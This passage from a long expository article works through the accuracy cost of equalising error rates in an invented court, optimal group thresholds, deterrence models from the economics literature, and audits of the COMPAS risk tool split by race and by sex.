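The method also works when only verdicts are available. The earlier invented court, with 1,000 men and 200 women, convicted 20% of innocent men and 95% of guilty men, compared with 10% of innocent women and 90% of guilty women. To equalise these rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, the court would release 4.2% of the men it had convicted, chosen at random, and convict 10.2% of the women it had acquitted, also chosen at random. It would then convict 19.2% of innocent defendants and acquit 9.0% of guilty defendants of either sex. Guilty men would make up 32 of the roughly 34 men released, and 9 of the 10 newly convicted women would be innocent. Wrong verdicts would rise from 100 to about 138,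 and accuracy would fall from 91.7% to 88.5%.

Equalizing error rates can sacrifice less accuracy when the court starts from a score instead of a verdict, because a score distinguishes weak cases from strong ones. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best rule with equal error rates needs only each person's group and true probability of guilt given all the evidence. A good approximation to that probability works nearly as well. Suppose that, among the guilty and the innocent of each group, the share of people whose approximate probability is above any threshold is within 1 percentage point of the share whose true probability is above it. The expected loss is then within 2.8 percentage points of the lowest possible with equal error rates, if each error counts as 1.

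The score from an ordinary trained model may lack information that a fair rule needs. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Woodworth and colleagues that adjusting a finished model to equalize error rates can leave it less accurate than the best model with equal error rates. This is compatible with the guarantee by Hardt and colleagues, which applies in full only when the score is the true probability.

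### Equal error rates in the worked court

Men and women in the worked court have the same curve, and each point on it corresponds to one value of *x*, so the best rule with equal error rates uses the same evidence threshold for both. Deciding some verdicts by lot would only move the court below the curve. The court can therefore treat its 2,000 defendants as one group with a base rate of 65%, and the formula gives a threshold of 1 − ½ ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.69.

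| | Men, most accurate rule | Women, most accurate rule | Men, equal error rates | Women, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to convict | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Probability of guilt at that threshold | 50% | 50% | 68% | 35% |
| Guilty and convicted | 764 | 421 | 724 | 452 |
| Guilty and acquitted | 36 | 79 | 76 | 48 |
| Innocent and convicted | 76 | 79 | 49 | 122 |
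| Innocent and acquitted | 124 | 421 | 151 | 378 |
| Wrongful conviction rate | 38% | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| Wrongful acquittal rate | 5% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of mistaken convictions | 9% | 16% | 6% | 21% |
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 84.1% | 87.5% | 83.0% |

Overall accuracy falls from 86.5% to 85.2%, or about 25 more wrong verdicts. The court convicts 27 fewer innocent men but 43 more innocent women, so wrongful convictions rise from 155 to 171. It also acquits 40 more guilty men and 31 fewer guilty women. The gap between the sexes in the share of convictions that are mistaken widens from 7 points to 15, in the direction that Chouldechova's identity requires.

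Accuracy falls only slightly because the verdicts that change were doubtful. The court now acquits about 67 men whose probability of guilt is between 50% and 68%, and convicts about 75 women whose probability is between 35% and 50%. Many of the original verdicts on these 142 people were wrong.

For the same reason, the first steps towards equality reduce accuracy the least. With thresholds of 0.52 for men and 0.88 for women, the wrongful conviction rates would be 30% and 19%, which halves the original gap. Accuracy would fall by 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for closing the gap completely.

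In this court, requiring equal error rates means ignoring sex as evidence. The accuracy-maximising rule counts being male as a reason to convict, because men on trial are guilty more often than women on trial, while the constrained rule uses only *x*. Whether a court may fairly use sex this way is a separate question.

The same figures could arise in a court where equal error rates have the opposite effect. Suppose the court's records contain a different number, *z*, which equals *x* + 0.69 for men and *x* for women. This *z* might measure something that is itself more common among the men on trial, such as earlier offences. The odds of guilt are now e^(2*z* − 2) for everyone, so once the court knows *z*, a defendant's sex gives no further information about guilt. The most accurate rule ignores sex and convicts everyone with *z* above 1. To equalise the error rates, the court must use a different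 threshold for each sex, convicting men with *z* above 1.38 and women with *z* above 0.69.

Hardt and colleagues construct a similar pair of cases to show a limit of their own criterion. One court profiles by sex, and the other relies on a relevant fact that is distributed unequally between the sexes. The two courts would have identical error rates, and no one could tell them apart from data on guilt, group and score.

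### The best threshold for each group

The thresholds in the worked court follow from a general formula. The first case is a court that must convict the same share of guilty men as of guilty women, but may let the wrongful conviction rates differ. For each group, *g* is the share of all defendants who belong to that group and are guilty. In the worked court, *g* is 0.40 for men and 0.25 for women.

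Convicting a man with probability of guilt *p*, instead of acquitting him, adds 2*p* − 1 to the expected number of correct verdicts. It also adds to the share of guilty men convicted, in proportion to *p* / *g*. The accuracy-maximising court convicts guilty men more often than guilty women, so the constrained court attaches a price, λ, to this second effect. It convicts a man only if 2*p* − 1 exceeds λ*p* / *g*. For a woman the price becomes a subsidy of the same form. Rearranging gives

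threshold for men = 1 / (2 − λ / *g*), threshold for women = 1 / (2 + λ / *g*).

With λ at zero, both thresholds are 50%. The court raises λ until it convicts guilty men and guilty women at the same rate, which in the worked court happens at λ = 0.214. The thresholds are then 1 / (2 − 0.214 / 0.40) = 68% and 1 / (2 + 0.214 / 0.25) = 35%, as in the table. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) states the thresholds in this form and finds λ by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie.

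*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding rules in terms of the likelihood ratio. Without a constraint, the court convicts when the ratio exceeds the number of innocent people in the group divided by the number of guilty ones. To equalise wrongful conviction rates, the court adds τ to the number of innocent people for one group and subtracts it for the other. With these numbers expressed as shares of all defendants, the worked court needs τ = 0.115. The men's threshold rises from 0.10 / 0.40 to 0.215 / 0.40, and the women's falls from 0.25 / 0.25 to 0.135 / 0.25. Both are now 0.54, which again corresponds to evidence of 0.69.

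Hu and colleagues also prove that accuracy never rises as the court moves τ away from zero to reduce the gap. The court should therefore use the smallest adjustment that brings the gap within its tolerance.

In the worked court, equalising either error rate also equalises the other, because the two sexes have the same curve. In general, equalising one rate leaves the other unequal. Equalising both adds a second constraint and often requires deciding some verdicts by lot. With smooth curves, a court that equalises only one rate never needs lots, because it can choose a point on each group's own curve at the same height or the same horizontal position.

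The method extends to more than two groups. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) derive the best rules when each combination of characteristics, such as sex and race, forms its own group with its own weight. Adding a group with a lower curve lowers the limit for all the others.

### A 90% standard of proof

The 90% standard of proof, derived earlier, counts a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Yang and colleagues build such weightings directly into their rules. The argument that equal error rates reduce the court's accuracy still applies, but the loss is now in weighted accuracy.

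In the worked court, the odds of guilt have to reach 9 instead of 1, which adds ½ ln 9 = 1.10 to every evidence threshold.

| | Men, 90% standard | Women, 90% standard | Men, equal error rates | Women, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to convict | 1.41 | 2.10 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Probability of guilt at that threshold | 90% | 90% | 95% | 83% |
| Wrongful conviction rate | 8.0% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
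| Wrongful acquittal rate | 28% | 54% | 42% | 42% |
| Share of mistaken convictions | 2.7% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 5.9% |

The higher standard reduces wrongful convictions for both men and women, but it leaves innocent men more than four times as likely as innocent women to be convicted, compared with 2.4 times at a 50% threshold. The absolute gap between their conviction rates falls from 22 percentage points to 6.

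Equal error rates barely change the total number of innocent people convicted, which stays at about 25 of the 700 on trial. The loss in accuracy comes mainly from freeing more guilty people, about 541 instead of 491. The court acquits 112 more guilty men and 61 fewer guilty women. Under the 9-to-1 weighting, the total loss rises from 715 to 773, or 8%.

The single threshold also departs from the stated 90% standard of proof, because the court convicts women who are only 83% likely to be guilty and acquits men who are 94% likely to be. A judge who applied the 90% standard to every defendant could not produce equal error rates here.

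### Evidence of unequal quality

In the worked court, unequal error rates came entirely from unequal base rates. They can also come from differences in the evidence. Suppose that half the men and half the women are guilty, and that the evidence against guilty women has a mean of 3 instead of 2. The other means (2 for guilty men and 0 for innocent people) and all the standard deviations stay the same.

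The most accurate rule puts each threshold midway between the two means, at 1.0 for men and 1.5 for women. Both of its error rates are 15.9% for men and 6.7% for women. Accuracy is 84.1% for men, 93.3% for women and 88.7% overall.

The women's ROC curve now lies above the men's everywhere except at the corners, so no threshold can give women the men's error rates. The best point both groups can reach is the men's most accurate point, where both error rates are 15.9%. Accuracy is then 84.1% for both groups, which is lower than before for women and no higher for men.

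To get women to that point, the court could first judge them as accurately as possible and then reverse a randomly chosen 10.6% of the verdicts. Out of 1,000 women, this would make about 99 correct verdicts wrong and correct 7 mistaken ones, raising the number of errors from 67 to 159. In the two-threshold version, the court would randomize only the less certain verdicts. It would acquit women with evidence below 0.49, convict those with evidence above 2.51 and toss a coin for the 31% in between.

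Instead of holding a lottery, a court could decide by some irrelevant detail of the case, or convict some women while acquitting others against whom the evidence is stronger. All these procedures deliberately waste information about women. Because the base rates are equal, the procedures also satisfy predictive parity, with 15.9% of convictions mistaken for each sex.

The best rule can waste information because, at the optimum, the Lagrange multipliers on the two equal-error constraints cancel the direct value of a correct verdict on a woman and double the value of a correct verdict on a man. The court would therefore gain nothing from better evidence about women, but better evidence about men would let it judge both sexes more accurately. If the mean for guilty men also rose to 3, accuracy would return to 93.3% for everyone. Hardt and colleagues count this incentive among the advantages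 of their criterion, because the decision-maker bears the loss from poor evidence about any group. A court, however, may have little power to improve the evidence that police bring to it.

Equalising only the wrongful conviction rate would lower accuracy by 0.7 points, to 88.1%, instead of by 4.6 points. The court could do this without drawing lots, by using an evidence threshold of 1.22 for both sexes. It would then convict 11.1% of innocent people of each sex, and acquit 22% of guilty men and 4% of guilty women.

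Hardt and colleagues found the same ordering in a case study of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which predicted default less well for minorities than for white borrowers. They modelled a lender that profits from a loan if the borrower is at least 82% likely not to default. Giving people who would not default the same chance of a loan in every racial group kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, while equalising both error rates across the groups kept 80.2%.

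Matsui Smola and Smola tested which group loses performance when error rates are made exactly equal, using two sets of income data and the COMPAS data, each split at random in ten ways. The harder-to-predict group lost nothing in any of the 30 cases. They measured performance as the share of positives correctly identified minus the share of negatives wrongly flagged, which base rates do not affect. Both groups can still lose accuracy, as men and women did in the worked court with unequal base rates.

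### When the cost is zero

Requiring equal error rates does not reduce accuracy when the most accurate rule already has them. This is always the case when the evidence is perfect, or when the groups have equal base rates and evidence of equal quality.

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, work out the exact conditions for two groups whose evidence is normally distributed. They ask when the best rule convicts guilty people at the same rate in both groups, whatever weights the court gives to the two errors. The answer is that three quantities must match:

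- the distance between the innocent mean and the guilty mean, divided by the standard deviation for the guilty
- the ratio between the standard deviations for the guilty and the innocent
- the ratio of guilty to innocent people.

The same conditions also equalise the wrongful conviction rates. They do not require the evidence to have the same distribution for women and men. If women's evidence had means of 5 and 9 and a standard deviation of 2, it would separate guilty from innocent as well as the men's evidence in the worked court, which has means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1. The worked court fails only the third condition, and the court with better evidence about women fails only the first.

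For one particular weighting of the two errors, groups that differ can still have the same wrongful conviction rate by coincidence. Suppose 50% of men and 82% of women are guilty, and the guilty mean is 2 for men and 3 for women. The higher base rate lowers the women's threshold from 1.5 to 1.0, the same as the men's, and the most accurate rule convicts 16% of innocent people of each sex. Requiring equal wrongful conviction rates then does not reduce accuracy. A 90% standard, however, convicts 1.8% of innocent men and 4.2% of innocent women.

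Equalizing error rates can also leave accuracy unchanged because the evidence is poor. If 80% of men and 90% of women on trial are guilty, and no evidence changes the odds of guilt by more than a factor of two, the most accurate rule convicts everybody. Its error rates are then the same for men and women, at 100% for the innocent and 0% for the guilty.

### General bounds on the loss

The exact loss depends on the full distribution of the evidence, which is rarely known. Several results limit it using less information.

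Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive a ceiling on the accuracy of any rule with equal error rates. For each group, take the largest difference that any rule can achieve between the share of guilty people convicted and the share of innocent people convicted. Let *D* be the smaller of the two groups' values, and let *r* be the share of all defendants who belong to the rarer class, whether that is the guilty or the innocent. Then

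accuracy ≤ (1 − *r*) + *r* × *D*.

The first term is the accuracy a court would achieve by giving everyone the more common verdict, and the second limits how much evidence can add. In the court with better evidence about women, *r* is 0.5 and *D* is the men's 0.683, so the ceiling is 84.1%, which equals the accuracy of the best rule. In the worked court with unequal base rates, *r* is 0.35 and the ceiling is 88.9%. This is higher than the 86.5% the court achieves without any constraint, so the bound can't be used to estimate the cost in that court.

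Zhong and Tandon also let the error rates differ by up to a set tolerance. Their ceiling on accuracy then rises by the tolerance multiplied by the share of defendants in the group with better evidence, until the other group's limit determines the ceiling instead. In the court with unequal evidence, a tolerance of 5 percentage points raises the ceiling to 86.6%. The court can reach that ceiling by reversing fewer of the women's verdicts, which recovers more than half of the lost accuracy.

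For COMPAS, they estimate an accuracy ceiling of 69.5% with exactly equal error rates and 80.1% without that constraint. The figures are 72.4% and 81.4% for data on law students, and 89.0% and 91.4% for data on adult incomes. A real classifier may fall well short of either ceiling, so the difference between them is not an estimate of how much accuracy the constraint would take away.

Matsui Smola and Smola give a lower bound on the error that uses only the groups' base rates, their conviction rates and the overall base rate. Under equal error rates, the gap in conviction rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the share of guilty people convicted and the share of innocent people convicted. Dividing the first gap by the second therefore shows how well the verdicts separate guilty from innocent. The bound is

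share of wrong verdicts ≥ *r* × (1 − gap in conviction rates / gap in base rates).

In the worked court, the single threshold convicts 77.3% of men and 57.5% of women. This gap of 19.8 points is 0.66 of the 30-point difference in base rates, so the lower bound on the court's error rate is 0.35 × (1 − 0.66) = 11.9%. The actual error rate is 14.8%. The bound is exact when guilty people are the majority and the court convicts all of them. If a court with equal error rates convicted men and women equally often despite their different base rates, its verdicts would carry no information about guilt, and at least 35% of them would be wrong.

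Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that if two groups must have equal average losses, the overall average cannot be lower than the lowest average achievable for either group alone. This holds for any kind of loss, including wrong verdicts. In the court with unequal evidence, the lowest achievable share of wrong verdicts for men is 15.9%, so the overall share must be at least 15.9%, which matches the exact answer. However, the bound applies to equal average losses, and equal error rates don't guarantee those when base rates differ. In the worked court, men and women have equal error rates, but 12.5% of verdicts for men and 17.0% for women are wrong.

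When each person's probability of guilt, *p*, is available, a court can estimate the loss in accuracy instead of only bounding it. The best unconstrained accuracy is the average across people of the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Sharma, Koç and colleagues extend this calculation to rules that limit the gap between groups in the share of positives correctly identified. They use half of the sample to estimate the thresholds and the other half to estimate the error and the remaining gap, and they prove that the estimates converge on the true values as the sample grows. Their method equalises only one error rate, so the loss it estimates would be a minimum for a standard that equalises both.

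## Models in which people respond to the conviction rule

The theorems and calculations so far take the number of guilty people in each group as fixed. But if people know how a court convicts, its rule may influence how many of them commit crimes. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) studies a court whose only aim is to minimize crime. When evidence is equally informative about every group, the rule that minimizes crime has equal error rates across groups.

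### The decision to commit a crime

In the model, each person chooses between committing a crime and their best lawful alternative, such as a job. The reward from the crime, the value of the alternative and the harm from a conviction vary from person to person, and the court cannot observe them. The distributions of these quantities can differ between men and women, for instance because their job opportunities differ. After people have chosen, the court sees noisy evidence about everyone and applies a conviction rule it announced in advance.

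An innocent person may also be convicted, so what matters is how much a crime adds to the risk. Committing the crime pays when

(reward − value of the alternative) / penalty ≥ chance of conviction if guilty − chance of conviction if innocent.

The right-hand side is the gap between the two conviction rates, which equals 1 minus the wrongful acquittal rate minus the wrongful conviction rate. A rise of one percentage point in either error rate therefore weakens deterrence by the same amount. In *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) trace this result to the economist Png.

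In the example court, the most accurate rule convicts men with evidence above 0.31 and women with evidence above 1.00. Under this rule, committing a crime raises the chance of conviction by 58 percentage points for a man and 68 for a woman. Suppose a conviction would cost someone the equivalent of $10,000, and a crime would bring in $6,200 more than lawful work. The crime is then worth committing only if it raises the chance of conviction by less than 62 percentage points, so a man commits it and a woman does not. The man's chance of conviction is 95% if he commits the crime and 38% if he stays innocent.

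### The rule that minimises crime

Widening the gap for a group can only reduce its crime rate, so the court should make each group's gap as wide as possible. Convicting at a particular strength of evidence widens the gap if that evidence is more common among the guilty than among the innocent, and narrows it otherwise. The best rule is therefore to convict whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. This rule does not depend on rewards, alternatives or penalties. If the evidence has the same distribution for guilty men as for guilty women, and the same distribution for innocent men as for innocent women, both sexes have the same threshold and error rates.

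In the worked court that threshold is 1.00. The table calculates the gap before rounding.

| Evidence needed to convict | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (most accurate for men) | 95% | 38% | 58 points |
| 0.69 (most accurate with equal error rates) | 90% | 24% | 66 points |
| 1.00 (most accurate for women) | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| 1.41 (90% standard of proof, men) | 72% | 8% | 64 points |
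| 2.10 (90% standard of proof, women) | 46% | 2% | 44 points |

On the ROC chart, the gap is the curve's height above the diagonal, which is greatest where the curve's slope is 1. That point is also the most accurate for the women, because half of them are guilty.

For the men, the rule with the widest gap between the guilty and the innocent in their risk of conviction is far from the most accurate one. If the court raised the men's threshold from 0.31 to 1.00 and nobody changed their behaviour, it would acquit 91 more guilty men and convict 44 fewer innocent ones, and accuracy for men would fall from 88.8% to 84.1%. Crime would still fall once men responded to the new threshold, because an innocent man's risk of conviction would drop by 22 points and a guilty man's by only 11.

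So many men on trial are guilty that the most accurate rule convicts a man on evidence of 0.5, even though that evidence is more typical of innocent people. Such a rule gives men less reason to obey the law. Jung and colleagues explain that people can't control their group's base rate, so using it in verdicts distorts their incentives. Once the crimes have happened, though, a court that wants correct verdicts has a reason to use the base rate, so the court must commit in advance to ignoring it.

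The crime-minimising rule generally violates predictive parity, and it uses different probability thresholds for men and women unless their crime rates are equal. At base rates of 80% for men and 50% for women, evidence of 1.00 corresponds to an 80% probability of guilt for a man and a 50% probability for a woman.

### Policing and unequal evidence

In the basic model, the court judges everyone. Jung and colleagues also consider a model in which police choose how often to inspect each group and want as many successful inspections as possible. If the police inspect both groups, they shift their effort towards the one with more crime until the crime rates are equal. The court's best rule still has equal error rates among the people inspected, and when the crime rates are equal, it also satisfies predictive parity.

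The inequality then comes from who gets inspected. If police inspect 30% of men and 15% of women, and the court convicts 16% of the innocent people inspected in each group, it convicts 4.8% of all innocent men and 2.4% of all innocent women. Under some assumptions about how crime responds to expected punishment, this division of police effort produces the highest crime rate possible with the court's best thresholds.

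Differences in the quality of evidence are a more serious problem for equal error rates. In the earlier court with stronger evidence against guilty women, the widest possible gap is 68 points for men and 87 for women. Equalising both error rates would require equal gaps, so the women's gap would have to fall to 68 or less, which could raise crime among women without reducing it among men. Equalising only the wrongful conviction rate, with a threshold of 1.22 for both sexes, would leave gaps of 67 points for men and 85 for women. Jung and colleagues prove that, when evidence follows a normal distribution or one from some similar families, equalising a single error rate always leads to less crime than equalising the gaps. They recommend looking for the cause of unequal evidence before constraining the verdicts.

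### Penalties that differ between groups

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty allow the evidence to differ between groups. They equalise the error rates by deciding some verdicts at random, then adjust the penalties until the groups' base rates match, so that equal error rates and predictive parity both hold.

In this model, people obey the law if the cost of obeying is less than the penalty multiplied by the gap. The cost is negative for people who would rather obey anyway. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Suppose women are the group with the lower costs and the gap is 68 points for both sexes. If the penalty is 2 units for everyone, 91% of women and 64% of men obey the law. To bring the men up to 91%, the court must raise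 their penalty to 3.46 units, which is 73% more than the women's penalty.

With equal penalties, 25% of convicted men and 67% of convicted women would be innocent. With the heavier penalty for men, 67% of each group would be innocent. The heavier penalty produces predictive parity by making convictions of men less reliable, because fewer men are guilty but the court still convicts 16% of the innocent ones.

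Penalties must differ whenever one group's costs of obeying are higher across the whole distribution. In other cases, a single penalty can work. If costs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in one group, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in the other, the right common penalty brings both groups to 84% compliance. If the first group's mean is −1 instead, equal treatment would require the court to reward convictions, and compliance would fall to 16% in both groups. Penn and Patty do not settle whether different penalties for the same verdict can be justified.

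### Who stands trial

In these models, guilty and innocent members of a group are equally likely to be tried. In reality, prosecutors charge offenders far more often than law-abiding people. Lando and Mungan argue in *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* (2015) that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence less than the standard formula implies, because obeying the law already makes a trial unlikely.

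Suppose 20% of offenders and 0.1% of everyone else stand trial. The gap that matters to a potential offender is now

0.20 × share of guilty defendants convicted − 0.001 × share of innocent defendants convicted.

The gap is widest when the court convicts at any likelihood ratio above 0.001 / 0.20, or 0.005. In the worked example, the court would then convict on any evidence above −1.65, and 95% of innocent defendants would be convicted. Minimising crime is therefore not acceptable as a court's only goal. It also does not always lead to equal error rates. If innocent men were tried twice as often as innocent women, the crime-minimising rule would convict 90% of innocent male defendants and 95% of innocent female defendants.

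Mistaken identity complicates the formula further. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, points out that people who commit a crime can still be convicted of someone else's. They face that risk whether or not they offend, so it has little influence on their decision to offend. Garoupa and Rizzolli dispute his conclusion. Convicting the wrong person can also end the search for the real offender, which makes crime safer.

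Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, adds that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful. This effect depends on the share of convictions that are mistaken. When base rates differ, equal error rates make that share higher in the group with the lower base rate. If employers took a convict's sex into account, a conviction would carry less stigma in that group and might deter its members less.

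Penn and Patty's method also works only if the base rate among defendants follows the crime rate, and it may not. Suppose 400 of 10,000 men commit a crime, and prosecutors charge 80 of them along with 20 innocent men, so the base rate is 80%. If heavier penalties halve the number of offenders, prosecutors might charge 40 guilty men and the same 20 innocent ones, and the base rate would fall to 67%. But if the innocent defendants are people whom the police mistook for the real offenders, their number would probably halve too, and the base rate would stay at 80%.

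### What people know and how they respond

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the gap in a laboratory. In their first experiment, 48 students decided whether to take €10 from a partner, knowing the exact chances of a €10 fine if they stole and if they did not. When the fine fell on every thief and nobody else, 29% stole. The experimenters then reduced the gap from 100 points to 50 in three ways:

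| Thieves who escape the fine | Honest people fined | Participants who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 81% |
| 0% | 50% | 87% |
| 25% | 25% | 77% |

The formula predicts the same effect in all three cases, and the results are close. In a second experiment with 144 students, the effects of the two errors differed more. When half of thieves escaped, 75% of participants stole, compared with 92% when half of honest people were fined. The difference disappeared when the experimenters changed the participants' starting money to equalise the expected gain in utility from stealing. This fits ordinary risk aversion, where a fine hurts more when a person has less money. The threshold that best deters crime can differ between two groups with identical evidence if one is more risk-averse.

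Sentencing may work in the opposite direction. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, found that Americans who were later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicts. If innocent defendants who are convicted generally receive lighter sentences, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence less than wrongful acquittals do.

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people their chances of being convicted. Even researchers struggle to measure a court's two error rates, as *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error* (Kanaya and Taylor, 2025) illustrates. People also seem to know little about the more visible risks. *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks* cites a large national survey as evidence that the link between perceived and actual risks of punishment is negligible, and criticises economists for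 overlooking how much their conclusions depend on that link. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) again found that perceptions did not track the actual certainty, severity or speed of punishment.

Apel concludes in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* that people know the legal punishments imperfectly but are sensitive to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour relevant to them. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences only until the public realised that the true risk was still low. A change in the threshold for convicting men would be much harder to notice than a police campaign.

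### How far certainty deters

Durlauf and Nagin report substantial evidence that the certainty of punishment has a large deterrent effect, mainly from studies in which more police presence went with less crime. Tyler also ranks certainty above speed and severity, but describes the effects as weak. In one drug-law study he cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. The two assessments are compatible, because police presence can reduce crime in a city even if perceived risk explains little of why some residents offend more than others.

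Neither kind of study isolates the part of certainty that a court controls. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, treats certainty as a chain of probabilities, including the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest, and notes that equal changes in each may not deter crime equally. He reads the evidence as showing that the chance of being caught matters most. The evidence therefore gives some support to the idea that people respond to risk, but it does not show how much crime would fall if a court widened its gap from 58 points to 68.

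People may also obey the law because they consider the authorities legitimate. Tyler finds that legitimacy influences compliance more than fear of punishment does, and that it depends on whether people see procedures as consistent and unbiased. A court that openly applied one evidence threshold to both sexes might therefore lead some people to obey the law, even if they never estimate their chances of conviction.

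Penn and Patty's method relies on the size of the penalty, and the evidence that penalty size affects offending is weaker. Nagin reviews a study of California's three-strikes law that found arrest rates about 20% lower among people who faced a much longer sentence for their next serious offence. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment. In a national survey, young men thought their risk of jail for car theft rose by 5 percentage points when they became adults, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

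Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters little crime, perhaps none. Changes to short penalties may have more effect, since a randomised trial found that the imminent threat of even a brief jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Adjusting penalties to equalise base rates is therefore more plausible for minor offences than for crimes that already carry long sentences.

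## Audits of risk tools in use, by race and by sex

The deterrence models depend on a court's two error rates, which no court can publish because nobody observes guilt. Most of the data on unequal error rates therefore comes from software that predicts whether a person will commit a new crime. Judges and prison staff consult its scores when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. Researchers can compare its predictions with records of new arrests over the next few years.

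A defendant is already guilty or innocent on the day of the trial, but a risk tool predicts an event that has not happened yet. If a tool gives 100 people a 60% risk of reoffending and 40 of them never reoffend, its estimate was accurate for the group, even though an audit with a 50% threshold counts those 40 people as errors. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated above the threshold, is the counterpart of the wrongful conviction rate. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders rated below the threshold.

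The later record, usually a new arrest or charge, is also an imperfect measure of crime. The data scientist Downey points out in *Fairness by Gender* that most crimes never lead to a charge, and that the chance of a charge depends on where police patrol, whether witnesses cooperate and whom prosecutors pursue.

### The COMPAS dispute

In *Machine Bias*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported that COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe, was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, with errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400. They counted a new offence within two years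 as reoffending if it led to a jail booking, but excluded traffic tickets and missed court dates.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated every score above low as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's user guide says supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
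|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who did not reoffend | 37% | 41% |

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. *Response to ProPublica*, which the company published under its later name, equivant, defends the scores on the grounds of "accuracy equity and predictive parity". The last row of the table supports the company, because among people the tool flagged, Black defendants were slightly more likely than white defendants to reoffend.

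Both sides counted the same wrongly flagged defendants but divided by different totals. The tool wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, or 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of the 2,174 it flagged. It wrongly flagged 349 white defendants, or 23% of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend and 41% of the 854 it flagged. Chouldechova's identity shows that, with these base rates, the two groups could not have had equal percentages on both measures.

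The difference in base rates explains only part of the gap. If, in both groups, the tool had flagged the same share of reoffenders and the same share of its flags had been mistaken, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because the tool flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending inflated the false positives. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica replied that counting only high scores made the disparity larger. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a high score. ProPublica also cited a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal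 history and later reoffending. Because this regression compares people with the same outcome, it measures a version of the error-rate gap and does not refute Northpointe's point about predictive parity.

In one of its replies, ProPublica wrongly infers from likelihood ratios that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. By its own figures, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, against 63% of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio was larger for white defendants (2.23 against 1.61), but their odds of reoffending before the score is considered were lower.

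Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe noticed an error in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had correctly dropped non-reoffenders it had observed for less than two years, but had kept 998 reoffenders from the same period. Without them, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates hardly change. The share of flags that were mistaken rises to 45% for Black defendants and 51% for white defendants. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but Northpointe's predictive parity becomes a little less exact.

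### The same data by sex

The Broward data give almost the opposite result when split by sex instead of race. ProPublica briefly mentioned that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Downey's *Algorithmic Fairness* (January 2025) repeated both sides' calculations for 5,819 men and 1,395 women. In the data, 47% of the men and 36% of the women reoffended. The first two columns below use ProPublica's threshold, which flags scores of 5 or more. The last two use the thresholds that would give men and women the same predictive values.

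| | Men, 5 or more | Women, 5 or more | Men, above 3.4 | Women, above 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 32% | 32% | 39% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 39% | 31% | 74% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 64% | 51% | 61% | 61% |

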